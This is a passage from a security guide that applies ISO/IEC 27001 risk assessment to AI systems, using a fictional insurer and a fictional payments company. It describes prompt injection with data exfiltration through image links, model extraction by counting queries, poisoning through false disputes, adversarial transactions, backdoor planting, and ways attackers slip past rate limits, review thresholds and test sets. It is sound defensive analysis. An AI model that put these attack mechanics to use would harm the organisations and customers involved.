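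For prompt injection, one of the guide's suggestions for limiting the damage is the "Agentic Rule of Two". In any session, an AI agent should do at most two of the following without human supervision:

- process untrusted input
- access private data or sensitive systems
- change anything or communicate with the outside.

The insurer's assistant reads untrusted invoices from claimants. If it also opens medical files, it shouldn't send emails or change records without an employee's approval.

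The third item is easy to misjudge because even an assistant that only displays summaries to staff can communicate with the outside, unless the insurer strips images and links from its output. OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* describes an attack in which the model puts sensitive data into the web address of an image. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server.

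### Deleting data that a model has already learned from

Deletion (8.10) removes a record from a database but does not change a model already trained on it. If an insurer erases a former policyholder's claims, an attacker might still use membership inference to discover that the current model was trained on them.

The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the record. The insurer retrains every quarter, so a deleted claim could be gone from the live model within three months, but only if each retraining starts from the downloaded base model. If it starts from last quarter's parameters, the claim may still influence the new version.

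Backups make deletion harder. The insurer keeps old data and models to recover from poisoning, and these still include the deleted claims. It could keep each backup for a fixed period, such as a year, along with a list of the claim numbers deleted since it was made. After an attack, it would remove those claims from the old data and retrain the model instead of restoring the old one.

Machine unlearning aims to remove a record's influence on a model without fully retraining it. Before relying on it, the insurer would want to check that membership inference works no better on the deleted claims than on claims the model never saw. A stronger attack than the one tested might still succeed.

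It is easier to keep sensitive data out of the parameters in the first place. OWASP suggests using statistical analysis to find fields that the developer can remove without affecting the model's performance. With masking (8.11), the insurer could replace policy numbers with random identifiers and exact ages with age bands. OWASP warns that the remaining details, such as places and times, may still identify a person.

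OWASP also describes Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), a method that limits how much a single record can affect the finished model. The developer divides the data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on new examples, the developer adds random noise to the votes, and a "student" model learns only from the results. Suppose 50 teachers vote 40 to 10 for "pay". Each claim has influenced only one teacher, so removing a claim could change at most one vote, for example making the result 39 to 11. The noise is meant to hide a difference this small. But each teacher trains on only a fiftieth of the claims, so it will probably learn little about rare kinds of fraud.

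The insurer doesn't have to train a language model on its documents if the model can access them through a retrieval store. The insurer can then delete a document from the store without retraining the model. The system can also check a user's access rights before it retrieves anything, as the OWASP AI Exchange recommends. Many retrieval stores also hold vectors, lists of numbers that represent each document for searching. An attacker may be able to recover information from the vectors, so the insurer has to protect and delete them too.

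### When a supplier discloses little

The effectiveness of the supplier controls (5.19 to 5.23) depends on the insurer's bargaining power. The insurer can write checks into its contract with the labelling company and visit the company's office. The chatbot's provider probably offers the same terms to everyone. The publisher of the downloaded model may have no contract with the insurer, so a control on supplier agreements would have no agreement to apply to.

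OWASP advises organisations to ask a supplier how it deals with each risk. If the answer remains unclear, the organisation can accept the risk, add its own protection or choose not to use the supplier. Public guides could help the insurer prepare its questions. *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, has a section on documentation requirements. The UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* is partly for organisations that plan to buy AI services.

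| Question for the supplier | What the insurer can do without an answer |
|---|---|
| Who could add to or change the training data? | Assume that outsiders could, and limit the loss from any one wrong output |
| How did the supplier test for backdoors? | Run its own tests, which will probably miss an unknown trigger |
| Does it store the insurer's prompts or train on them? | Remove personal data before sending a prompt |
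| Will it announce changes to the model? | Send the same test questions every day and investigate changed answers |
| How can a customer check that a downloaded file is genuine? | Choose a model whose publisher provides a hash or signature |

The answer to the third question may depend on an opt-out setting. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that some hosting companies monitor and log what customers send unless the customer opts out, and that a court could order those companies to hand over stored prompts.

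Some suppliers will answer all these questions by sending an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The certificate covers only the scope stated on it, which might include the supplier's servers but not the collection of its training data. The insurer should ask for the scope and, if possible, the Statement of Applicability. OWASP also suggests auditing third parties regularly, but a large AI developer is unlikely to let every customer audit it.

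When a supplier doesn't answer, the assessor still needs a rating. Silence isn't evidence of poisoning, but a low rating would reward the supplier for not answering. It would be better to give a range that includes the possibility of poisoning and check whether the insurer could bear that outcome. It probably could for a chatbot that explains policy terms, but for a model that approves payments, the insurer might prefer a slightly less accurate one with better documentation.

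The insurer and its hosting companies also need to agree who operates each control. OWASP recommends a responsibility matrix for this. Without this agreement, the insurer may assume that the chatbot's provider limits the number of queries, while the provider leaves that to its customers.

### How broadly to read the existing controls

*General controls* argues that ISO/IEC 27000 to 27005 apply to AI systems because these are IT systems, and that the standards cover the processes of security management "fully" as long as the organisation adds AI's assets, threats and points of attack. There is a good practical case for this, because the insurer's staff already maintain an inventory and approve changes, and a separate AI process might leave AI models outside the ordinary checks.

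Advisera's *How to handle artificial intelligence threats using ISO 27001*, an article from a seller of compliance software, shows how this argument can go wrong. It lists 11 threats to AI systems and recommends 11 Annex A controls, including information classification, access control and change management, but it doesn't match the controls to the threats. The controls don't include logging or monitoring, although model extraction is one of the threats, so a firm could implement all 11 and still let a broker copy its model. The article also defines an adversarial attack as submitting deceptive training data, which is poisoning, so it never addresses adversarial inputs to a finished model.

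The OWASP AI Exchange says that the controls on logging (8.15) and monitoring (8.16) fully cover the monitoring of a model, but adds that ISO/IEC 27002 has no details on the patterns of AI attacks. A firm that monitors only logins and server load could therefore describe 8.16 as implemented. Many firms also limit requests to keep their servers from overloading. If that limit is 100 requests a second, an attacker needs only about 20 seconds to send the 2,050 queries it takes to copy a logistic model.

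The OWASP AI Exchange's coverage ratings are also inconsistent. An older copy of its *Development-time threats* rates the coverage of operational security as full, while *Runtime conventional security threats* rates it as partial. OWASP lists removing data that is no longer needed as not yet covered in ISO/IEC standards, even though Annex A has a control on deletion. These ratings can help an assessor decide what to check, but they don't settle what Annex A covers.

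The broad reading is a reasonable way to organise controls, since "monitoring" can plausibly include monitoring a model. It becomes misleading when a control's title replaces a description of what the organisation does. The insurer could require every claim of coverage to name the attack, the step that the control interrupts, and the evidence that it works. If nobody can supply these details for an attack, the control doesn't cover it. The insurer's entry for 8.16, for example, might state that an analyst reviews any broker account that sends more than 50 similar queries in a day.

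There may also be legal reasons to be specific. The OWASP AI Exchange calls ISO/IEC 27001 control-focused, in contrast to laws such as the EU AI Act that focus more on outcomes, and recommends extra processes to show that risks are low enough. The label "control-focused" is debatable because the standard starts from risks, but a list of controls is still weak evidence of an outcome.

### Adding controls to the Statement of Applicability

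Even a broad reading leaves some gaps. One is hiding or rounding a model's probabilities, which the OWASP AI Exchange calls "OBSCURE CONFIDENCE". Another is its "RATE LIMIT", for which it states that ISO/IEC 27002 has no control. The insurer can add both to its Statement of Applicability under numbers of its own:

| Field | Added control 1 | Added control 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Limit each broker to 100 queries a day, with a total limit for all brokers | Show brokers "pay" or "investigate" without the probability |
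| Source | OWASP AI Exchange, RATE LIMIT, with the date of consultation | OWASP AI Exchange, OBSCURE CONFIDENCE, with the date of consultation |
| Annex A equivalent | None | None |
| Justification | Slows model extraction and the search for adversarial inputs | Prevents calculation of the parameters from exact probabilities; hinders inversion and membership inference |
| In place? | Partly: the total limit is missing | Yes |
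| What it doesn't stop | Attacks that need few queries; brokers who work together | Attacks that use only labels |

The two entries should refer to each other, because each control does little alone against a broker who wants to copy the model. A broker who sees exact probabilities can copy it without exceeding the daily limit, and one who sees only labels but has no limit might finish in minutes. Together, the controls lengthen the attack to about three weeks, which gives an analyst time to notice it. Because there is no limit on the brokers' combined queries, five who shared the work would need only about four days.

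Rate limits do much less against attacks that need few queries. The guide estimates that an adversarial patch takes tens of queries and that an attack prepared on a similar model takes none on the target. A standard prompt injection may work on the first attempt. The guide also accepts exceptions where a limit would block a necessary function, such as fraud detection that has to respond immediately. The brokers' tool doesn't have to respond immediately, so that exception doesn't apply to it.

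An organisation would breach clause 6.1.3 if it left out a control it considers necessary. It may still be reluctant to add controls, because a certification audit covers every control listed as applicable in its Statement of Applicability.

### Accepting a risk that no control removes

Prompt injection always leaves some residual risk for the risk owner to consider. In an example with invented figures, 24 invoices a year contain hidden instructions for the insurer's assistant, and a quarter of them produce a misleading summary. Staff catch four of those six by reading the original invoices. The other two lead to false payments of $3,000 each, so the expected loss is $6,000 a year. The insurer's criteria allow up to $10,000 for this kind of risk, and working without the assistant would cost $80,000 a year in staff time.

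The head of claims could reasonably accept this risk, but the decision depends on the estimates. If the other figures stay the same, the expected loss reaches $10,000 at 40 such invoices a year. The record of acceptance should therefore include that invoice count and an expiry date. If staff find more than ten hidden instructions in a quarter, the insurer should reassess the risk immediately. It should also reassess the risk before giving the assistant a new permission, since the $3,000 figure assumes the assistant can't make payments itself.

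Sometimes an organisation can accept a risk because nobody would gain from the attack. OWASP gives the example of a model that diagnoses skin diseases from photographs. Patients normally have no reason to mislead it, but one might fake a disease to get compensation from a restaurant. The insurer can't use this argument for its claims model, because every claimant would gain from a wrong "pay" decision.

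If a risk still exceeds the criteria after every affordable control, the insurer can share the loss or give up the activity. ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't prevent it from raising the threshold instead, but a threshold that rises whenever a risk exceeds it doesn't limit risk. The insurer should therefore change its criteria only at a scheduled review and apply the new ones to the whole register. Until then, it could allow a temporary exception that someone senior to the risk owner has to sign.

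## What does a completed assessment look like?

This example applies clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 from start to finish to a fictional payments company, using invented figures. The company handles a million card payments a week for online shops. Its classifier, a random forest that combines the votes of many decision trees, gives each payment a fraud score from 0 to 99, which the company returns to the shop through an interface. Every week the company tunes the classifier on the 2,000 payments that customers have disputed as fraudulent and on 2,000 randomly chosen undisputed ones.

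Stripe, a real payments company, works in a similar way. Its models score payments from 0 to 99 and learn from payments that shops mark as fraudulent, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* lists disputes among the outcomes a scoring model adapts to.

### The criteria

The company sets its scales before it rates anything:

| Rating | Likelihood | Impact, as loss per event |
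|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in 30 years | Under €10,000 |
| 2 | Once in 10 to 30 years | €10,000 to €50,000 |
| 3 | Once in 3 to 10 years | €50,000 to €250,000 |
| 4 | Once in 3 years to once a year | €250,000 to €1.25 million |
| 5 | More than once a year | Over €1.25 million |

The company multiplies the likelihood and impact ratings and accepts the risk if the product is 8 or less. Two further rules keep assessments comparable. A campaign by one group counts as one event, however many payments it involves. If an attack discloses sensitive facts about customers, its impact is rated at least 4, even if the company loses little.

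### The register

| Risk and owner | Scenario | First rating | Treatment | Residual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning; head of fraud prevention | A ring disputes honest payments so that the classifier learns from false labels | 4 × 4 = 16 | Trusted test set, limits per account, approval before release | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Membership inference; head of customer data | Someone with a merchant account finds out whether a payment was in the training data | 2 × 4 = 8 | None: the company retains the risk | 2 × 4 = 8 |
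| Extraction; head of merchant services | Someone opens a merchant account and copies the classifier from its scores | 3 × 3 = 9 | Coarser scores, query limits | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Adversarial transactions; head of payments | Thieves shape payments with stolen cards so that the classifier passes them | 5 × 3 = 15 | Training on artificial frauds | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| The same, second round | The same | 4 × 3 = 12 | Human review of large payments | 4 × 2 = 8 |

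The head of merchant services owns the extraction risk, for instance, because that person decides what shops see.

### Poisoning through false disputes

The ring buys ordinary goods with its own cards and disputes the payments as fraud, and the refunds help pay for the attack. After the next tuning, the classifier flags more honest payments of that kind. Shops complain, so the company raises the score at which it blocks a payment, and the ring's real frauds with stolen cards get through.

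The head of fraud prevention expects this about once in two years, which gives it a likelihood rating of 4. Microsoft's starting table gives poisoning a low likelihood, but here any cardholder can add to the training data by filing a dispute. The ring doesn't need many false disputes, because 200 in a week would make up 0.02% of the payments but 10% of the fraud examples.

The company estimates a loss of €400,000 per event, so impact also rates 4. For a rough comparison, *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated attacks on bank fraud models that were retrained every week or every two weeks. The attackers made modest transfers from the accounts of thirty victims. Any transfer the model missed entered the next training set as legitimate, and the attackers then tried larger sums. Over two months, attackers without full knowledge of the model stole between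 €41,995 and €388,342 on average, depending on the model and their strategy. Weekly retraining made no substantial difference to their success.

The comparison is imperfect. Those attackers had no control over the labels, whereas a false dispute sets the label directly, but they had malware on their victims' devices and could imitate each victim's habits. The company's estimate of €400,000 is slightly above the top of the simulated range, so it is cautious but not absurd.

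The treatment has three parts:

- **Trusted test set.** Investigators verify 3,000 payments, which the company keeps out of training.
- **Limits per account.** No more than two disputes per account and quarter enter the training data, so 200 false disputes require at least 100 accounts.
- **Approval before release.** The head of fraud prevention compares each new version with the old one on the test set and can keep the old one in use.

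Microsoft likewise advises organisations not to trust data from live use automatically when they train on it, but to treat it as new data.

The test set can't reliably detect small increases in false alarms. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 30 of the 3,000 payments. A jump to 60 would be obvious, but a rise to 32 could be chance. If the ring increases false alarms by 5% a week, each new version looks much like the last, but the number of false alarms nearly doubles in 13 weeks. The head of fraud prevention therefore also compares each version with the one from three months earlier.

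These measures lower the likelihood to 2. A rating of 1 would be hard to justify because *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports that several published defences failed against attackers who balanced damage against the risk of detection. Those experiments used models that predict a quantity rather than classify payments, but the ring targeting the company has the same incentive to stay unnoticed. The impact stays at 4 because the measures do little to limit the damage from an attack that gets past them.

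### Membership inference

The training data contains every disputed payment but only about one in 500 of the others. An attacker who establishes that a payment was in the data can raise their estimate of the chance that the customer disputed it from one in 500 to one in two. A disputed payment to a clinic or a casino could be sensitive, so the impact is 4.

The likelihood is 2 because few people could both use the attack and learn something from it. The shop that took the payment would learn nothing new, since it hears about a dispute anyway. Any other shop would need to know the card, the amount and the time to submit a matching payment.

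A product of 8 is just low enough to accept, and the head of customer data signs the acceptance. The coarser scores that the company introduces to counter extraction should also make this attack harder, but the company leaves the rating at 2 because it hasn't tested how much information three risk bands still reveal. It would have to reassess the risk if it began training on a new kind of personal data or let shops query the classifier without making a payment.

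### Extraction through the merchant interface

Anyone who passes the company's checks can open a merchant account and collect scores. Each query must be a real payment, which incurs a fee and leaves a record, so extracting the classifier is slower and more expensive than on a service that accepts any numbers. The company expects this to happen about once every seven years and rates the likelihood 3. It estimates a loss of €150,000 from merchants moving to a cheaper competitor that uses a copied classifier, and rates the consequence 3 as well. It assesses fraud that thieves prepare using the copy under the entry for adversarial transactions.

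The company replaces the score with three bands, "normal", "elevated" and "high", and limits new merchants to 500 scored payments a day. Stripe reports a risk level for payments too, and supplies the numerical score only with certain plans. It also alters the reported score of a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform. This must put a few errors into an attacker's data, but Stripe doesn't present it as a defence, and so few errors probably wouldn't stop anyone from copying the model.

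Coarser scores give honest shops less control over which payments they block. By default, Stripe treats scores of 65 and above as elevated risk and 75 and above as high. A shop that sells cheap downloads might prefer to block only payments above 90, which it can't do with three bands. The company still gives exact scores to twelve of its largest merchants, whose contracts guarantee them, and has an analyst check these merchants' queries every week. Microsoft's framework allows an organisation to accept the risk of not applying a control and add a compensating one.

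With both measures, the likelihood falls to 2. The impact stays at 3, since the company can't take back a copy.

### Adversarial transactions

Thieves with stolen cards can choose the amount, the time and the shop. They have no access to the classifier, but they see whether each payment goes through. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, tested how much an attacker can learn from that alone. Their program proposed a payment, observed whether a simulated fraud detector accepted it, and adjusted the next one. In one test on synthetic data, the program neither knew nor controlled the past activity of the card and the payment terminal:

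| Classifier | Frauds caught without the attack | Attack success, first 300 attempts | Attack success, first 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82% | 24% | 28% |
| Neural network | 81% | 80% | 97% |

The two classifiers score equally well in an ordinary test, so that test doesn't show how they cope with an attacker who adapts. The random forest's advantage is also unreliable. On a dataset of real card payments, the program's success rate against it over 4,000 attempts ranged from 64% to 91%, depending on how many features the attacker could set. Thieves would also need a large supply of cards, since the company blocks a card when it detects a fraud.

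The company has recorded about three successful campaigns a year, with average losses of €120,000, which gives a risk score of 5 × 3 = 15. Unusually, the likelihood is based on the company's own count, although that count is a minimum.

For the first round of treatment, the company adopts a method that Paladini and colleagues tested. It takes legitimate payments from its records and changes the details that a thief can't easily imitate, such as the internet connection. It then labels the altered payments that fool the classifier as fraud and adds them to the training data. In the bank experiments, when attackers lacked full knowledge, a random forest detected the attack on 84% to 91% of victims without this training and 96% to 100% with it.

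The company nevertheless lowers the likelihood only from 5 to 4, or from three campaigns a year to one. The bank froze a victim's account after the first transfer it detected, whereas a thief who loses one card can continue with the next. The artificial frauds also resemble the attack in the experiment more closely than they would a new one. The method also increased false alarms by 13% to 83% across the models tested. If the company now stops 10,000 honest payments a week by mistake, it would stop between 1,300 and 8,300 more.

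The product is now 12, which is still too high, so the head of payments has staff review every payment above €5,000 before it goes through. In past campaigns, such payments accounted for €100,000 of the average €120,000 loss. If reviewers stop 90% of that €100,000, the loss falls to €30,000 and the impact to 2, which brings the product to 8.

The company selects payments for review by amount because a successful adversarial payment has a normal score. Such a payment would never enter a queue for payments with an elevated score, like the one Stripe's documentation describes. Lunghi and colleagues note that investigators see only a few suspicious payments, so a thief only has to get past the automatic checks. About 800 payments a week exceed €5,000. Reviewing them at six minutes each takes 80 hours, or two full-time employees. If the employees together cost €80,000 a year and prevent €90,000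 of losses, the control barely pays for itself, but the company's criteria require it to act.

### The Statement of Applicability

These are only the lines that follow from the four risks:

| Control | Justification | In place? |
|---|---|---|
| 8.16 Monitoring: weekly check of queries by merchants with exact scores | Extraction | Yes |
| 8.29 Testing: trusted test set of 3,000 payments | Poisoning | Yes |
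| 8.32 Change management: approval of each weekly version | Poisoning | Yes |
| Added 1: no more than two disputes per account and quarter enter training | Poisoning | Yes |
| Added 2: risk bands instead of exact scores | Extraction; also hinders membership inference | Partly: twelve merchants keep exact scores |
| Added 3: query limits for new merchants | Extraction | Partly: no joint limit for linked accounts |
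| Added 4: training on artificial frauds | Adversarial transactions | Yes |
| Added 5: staff review every payment above €5,000 | Adversarial transactions | No: reviewers start in January |

The ratings in the register should be read alongside the last column. Until January, adversarial transactions are rated 12 rather than 8. Extraction arguably remains at 9 until the company can apply a shared limit to linked accounts, because an attacker could otherwise open ten accounts and collect 5,000 scores a day. The company should record a current rating beside the planned one, and the owners should sign a temporary exception for any risk still above 8.

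### A second assessor

Three of the four residual ratings are exactly 8, the highest product the company accepts. One more point on either scale would make any of the three unacceptable. This could be a coincidence, but an assessor who knows the threshold can easily and unknowingly choose ratings that just meet it. The owners should therefore ask for the evidence behind these three ratings first.

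A second assessor might reasonably rate the poisoning entry one point lower on each scale, for a product of 9 instead of 16. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that even many fraudsters working in parallel would find it extremely hard to affect a fraud model's training, because production systems process so many transactions. The assessor might add that the company could limit the loss by returning to last week's version.

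The argument from volume is weaker for this company because it trains on all its disputes but only a few of its other payments. But nobody has measured how many false disputes it would take to mislead the classifier, so the second assessor could be right.

Both products are above 8, so the company has to treat the risk either way, but the score affects how urgent the risk is and how much treatment it needs. At 16, poisoning is the company's highest risk, and its likelihood has to fall by two points. At 9, it ranks well below adversarial transactions and level with extraction. Lowering the likelihood by one point would then give 2 × 3 = 6, and the per-account limits alone might achieve that.

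A range in money makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose the company considers 0.2, 0.5 or 1 event a year plausible, with a loss of €100,000, €400,000 or €2 million each time. Each cell shows the average yearly loss, followed by the product on the company's scales:

| Events per year | €100,000 per event | €400,000 per event | €2 million per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | €20,000 (9) | €80,000 (12) | €400,000 (15) |
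| 0.5 | €50,000 (12) | €200,000 (16) | €1 million (20) |
| 1 | €100,000 (12) | €400,000 (16) | €2 million (20) |

The low, middle and high estimates give €20,000, €200,000 and €2 million a year. The extremes are less likely than the middle, because both estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. Still, if the register showed only "16", the head of fraud prevention would not see this hundredfold range.

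If the three measures against poisoning cost €90,000 a year and reduce the attack's frequency to once in 20 years, they save €180,000 a year on the middle estimate, but on the low estimate they cost more than four times the entire expected loss. The company could narrow the range of estimates by investigating a random sample of 200 disputes. If 20 turn out to be false, it has reason to look for a ring, although some customers file false disputes only for the refund.

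### After a successful extraction

The residual rating of 8 for adversarial transactions assumes that nobody has a copy of the classifier. If the company discovers that somebody has made one, it can no longer rely on that rating. In experiments by Paladini and colleagues, attackers with no knowledge of the bank's model got 49% to 83% of their fraudulent transfers past it, and attackers with full knowledge got all of them through. Against a random forest, full knowledge also multiplied the sum stolen by 4.74 to 6.32.

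If the number of successful campaigns doubles from one to two a year, the likelihood rises from 4 to 5. Multiplying the loss of €30,000 by the same factors gives roughly €142,000 to €190,000, which raises the impact from 2 to 3. The risk score is then 5 × 3 = 15, as high as before any treatment, even though every control still works.

| | Likelihood | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 5 | 3 | 15 |
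| After treatment, classifier secret | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| After treatment, classifier copied | 5 | 3 | 15 |

This may overstate the effect. Full knowledge in the experiments included the training data and the algorithm, which a copy doesn't supply. Attackers who knew only the model's input features and retraining schedule gained no consistent benefit. Reviewers would still stop most payments above €5,000, so the thieves would have to make many more small ones. Against the neural network in the same experiments, full knowledge multiplied the attackers' takings by only about 1.5 to 2.5. With those factors, the impact might stay at 2, but a likelihood of 5 would still give a product of 10.

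An inexact copy of a classifier can still help an attacker fool the original. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) altered fraudulent card payments until they fooled a logistic regression, which cut the share of frauds it caught from 92% to 56%. They then tried 36 of the altered payments on a random forest trained on the same data, and 34 fooled it too. The sample is small, and a thief couldn't repeat the method directly, because nearly all the altered features were abstract combinations that nobody can set when making a payment. A copy of the company's classifier built from risk bands would also have less information to learn from than a model trained on the original data.

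While extraction is only a possibility, the company can weight the two cases by their chances, as the insurer did. Suppose the chance that an attacker has a copy in any given year is 5%, and that two campaigns of €165,000 follow. The average yearly loss from adversarial transactions is then:

0.95 × €30,000 + 0.05 × €330,000 = €45,000

That is half as much again as the €30,000 that the company would expect if it took secrecy for granted.

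The entry for adversarial transactions should therefore state what the company will do if it finds signs that someone has copied the model. It could lower the threshold for human review from €5,000 to €1,000 the same day, and hire temporary reviewers.

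## How is it checked that the controls work?

The payments company based its rating for adversarial transactions on the assumption that its reviewers will stop 90% of the losses from large manipulated payments. Nobody has tested that figure, and the thieves may change their methods once the reviewers start. Clauses 8 to 10 of ISO/IEC 27001 require the company to keep checking such assumptions and to correct what has gone wrong.

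### When to reassess

Clause 8.2 requires reassessment at planned intervals and when there are significant changes. For an office network, that may mean once a year and with each big project. The payments company releases a new classifier every week, so an annual assessment would cover one version in 52, but the company can't reassess everything every week either.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor's accurate conclusion about a leading AI developer may become misleading "within days or weeks". Each finding should therefore list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them no longer holds. They recommend periodic in-depth assessments for things that change slowly, such as governance; reviews after events such as a release or a serious incident; and automated monitoring for whatever changes fast.

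A risk register can work the same way if the organisation decides in advance what each event will trigger:

| Event | How the organisation learns of it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine retraining on the usual sources | It does the retraining | Run fixed tests and reassess only if a result leaves the agreed range |
| A new data source or labelling contractor | Its own change process | Reassess poisoning and membership inference before the first training run |
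| A supplier changes a rented model without notice | Regular test questions | Repeat the prompt injection tests and reassess if the results differ |
| A newly published attack | Threat intelligence | Check whether an attacker could get the access it needs, then test it |

A silent update is the hardest of these to notice, because a language model's answers vary even when nobody has changed it. Suppose the insurer sends its rented chatbot the same 200 injection attempts every week, and about 10 usually succeed. A week with 14 successes could be chance, but a week with 25 almost certainly means something has changed. The insurer should also add some new attempts each time, because the supplier may have trained the model to resist well-known attacks. That would improve the result on the old set without making the model much safer against other attacks.

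A newly published attack can count as a "change" even if nothing in the organisation is different, because the likelihood in the register is an estimate of what attackers can do, and the publication may have made it wrong. For example, a firm that had rated the likelihood of poisoning by the share of the training data an attacker controls should have reopened the entry in 2025, when experiments showed that a few hundred documents could be enough.

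### Measuring a control

Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to monitor, measure, analyse and evaluate its information security, and ISO/IEC 27004 gives guidance on how to do this. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, describe the process in the 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 27004. The organisation identifies what somebody needs to know and chooses relevant attributes to measure. Measuring an attribute gives a base measure, and combining base measures gives a derived measure. The organisation then applies its decision criteria to the derived measures to get an indicator, which it has to interpret.

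The head of payments needs to know whether human review works. Once the reviewers have started, the company could slip 50 imitation frauds of similar size into their queue over a month. If they stop 38, the base measures are the 50 frauds inserted and the 38 stopped, and the derived measure is the share stopped, 76%.

The decision criterion can come from the register, where the residual impact rating of 2 allows a loss of up to €50,000 per campaign. Smaller payments, which nobody reviews, account for €20,000, so at most €30,000 of the €100,000 in large payments can get through. Reviewers therefore have to stop at least 70%. The measured 76% meets the criterion, although it is well below the 90% that the company assumed.

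With only fifty tests, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 86%, so the control might still be failing. If the rate stayed at 76%, the company would need about 250 tests to rule out a rate below 70%. It would be easier to measure the share of large payments that staff have reviewed, but that share could reach 100% even if the reviewers approved everything.

### The Risk Measurement Framework

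Schröder and Breier used the steps of ISO/IEC 27004 to build a framework for measuring how much damage an attack on a neural network does and how much effort the attack takes.

The framework calculates damage from four values between 0 and 1. Accuracy is the share of all images that the network labels correctly. Precision is the share of images given a label that really belong to it, and recall is the share of images belonging to a label that receive it. The F1 score combines precision and recall. The framework subtracts each value from 1 and adds the results, so damage should be between 0 and 4.

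To measure effort, it counts the steps an attacker has to complete, such as choosing a backdoor or training a substitute model. It also records the time and computing resources the attack uses.

Schröder and Breier tried the framework on one network, which recognised German road signs and had no defences. They planted a backdoor by poisoning half of the training data, with a single sign category as the target:

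| Training data | Accuracy | Precision (average) | Recall (average) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Half poisoned | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds, and used 9% of the processor and about 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory. Schröder and Breier report a damage value of 4.62, which is above the maximum their description allows. The values in the table add up to 3.89 (0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.99). For the original network they report 0.1, but the same calculation gives 0.22. Anyone who adopts the framework should recalculate both damage values.

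They couldn't turn the effort into a single number, because steps, seconds and megabytes have no common unit. They also had no comparable results for other attacks or for networks with defences, so nobody can tell whether 21 steps is a lot. They still classify the risk as "critical" on a scale from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. That scale defines a minor risk partly by a low probability of attack, which the framework doesn't measure.

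The effort values also leave out the hardest part of many poisoning attacks, which is getting the data into the training set. An attacker who controls half of that set has far more access than most of the scenarios in the insurer's register assume. The 1,037 seconds include training the network, which the victim would normally do. The 6% accuracy probably applies to images that contain the trigger, because the developer would immediately notice such low accuracy on ordinary road signs. A useful report on a backdoor needs separate accuracy figures for images with and without the trigger.

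The framework is more useful for comparing the same model before and after a developer adds a control. The developer can run the same attack both times and see whether it does less damage or the attacker has to poison more images to do the same damage.

### What a passed test shows

In adversarial testing, an organisation authorises people to attack its system. A successful attack proves there is a gap in the controls, but a failed attack is harder to interpret.

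Suppose testers make 300 prompt injection attempts against the insurer's assistant and none works. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the probability of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, but only for attempts chosen at random from the same collection. This result doesn't apply to instructions written in another language or hidden in an image, or to an attack by someone who has studied the filter. Even at a success rate just under 1%, an attacker who automates 10,000 attempts could succeed almost 100 times.

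The test report should list the attacks tried, the number of attempts, what the testers knew, which version of the model they attacked and what they counted as success. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures rather than confirm the ones a company has selected, and that they protect the criteria against gaming. For example, a developer that already has the test attacks can train the model to resist those specific attacks.

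Testers can't check a model for a trigger they don't know, but they can test the backdoor detector. Engineers could plant 20 different backdoors in copies of the model and count how many the detector finds. If it finds 14, the insurer can estimate a detection rate of about 70% for similar backdoors, but not for kinds its engineers didn't think of.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda published in July, reports that reliable tools don't yet exist for many attacks specific to AI. One project it suggests is "purple-teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together and share findings during the test. The insurer could ask a tester with a broker's account to copy its claims model while an analyst watches the logs. This would show how long the copying takes and whether the monitoring raises an alarm before the copy is complete.

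### Internal audit, management review and correction

Clauses 9.2 and 9.3 require internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals. An internal auditor at the payments company might check that no more than two disputes per account per quarter enter the training data. The auditor could take the training file for a randomly chosen week and count the earlier disputes from each account in it, since reading the written procedure would show only that the rule exists.

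Suppose the auditor finds accounts with five disputes because the program starts a new count whenever a customer changes cards. Removing the extra disputes and retuning the classifier would correct the immediate problem. Clause 10 also requires the company to deal with the cause, so the company has to change how the program counts. It should then check the other weeks, since the residual likelihood of 2 for poisoning depended on the limit on disputes per account.

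An audit can also find that staff follow every rule even though the control has stopped working. If thieves learn that staff review payments above €5,000, they can keep each payment at €4,900. Staff would still review every payment above the limit, but the company's losses would rise. Measurement can reveal this if the company tracks losses from payments just below the limit as well as the reviewers' work.

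Top management decides what to do about such findings in the management review. It can pay for more reviewers, lower the limit, or refuse to extend a temporary exception. To decide, it needs to see the risks that depend on uncertain estimates, including the three whose residual ratings only just meet the company's criteria. A slide reporting only that 93 controls were reviewed would leave out this information.

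### Records for tracing poisoning

According to Gekker and colleagues, procedures for responding to security incidents cover data leaks reasonably well but mostly omit model theft, adversarial inputs and attacks on a model's integrity. They propose tools for investigating compromised training data and for restoring a version of the model known to be safe. These tools need records that an organisation has to start keeping before the attack.

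| Record | What investigators can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Identifier, source, account and arrival time of every training item | Which items came from the attacker |
| Who or what assigned each label, and any later change | Whether somebody altered the labels |
| A list and hash of the exact data used for each version | Which versions learned from those items |
| The parent version, software and settings for each training run | Which later versions inherited the effect |
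| Test results and the name of the person who approved the release | Whether there were warning signs |
| The model version behind each output | Which decisions may be wrong |

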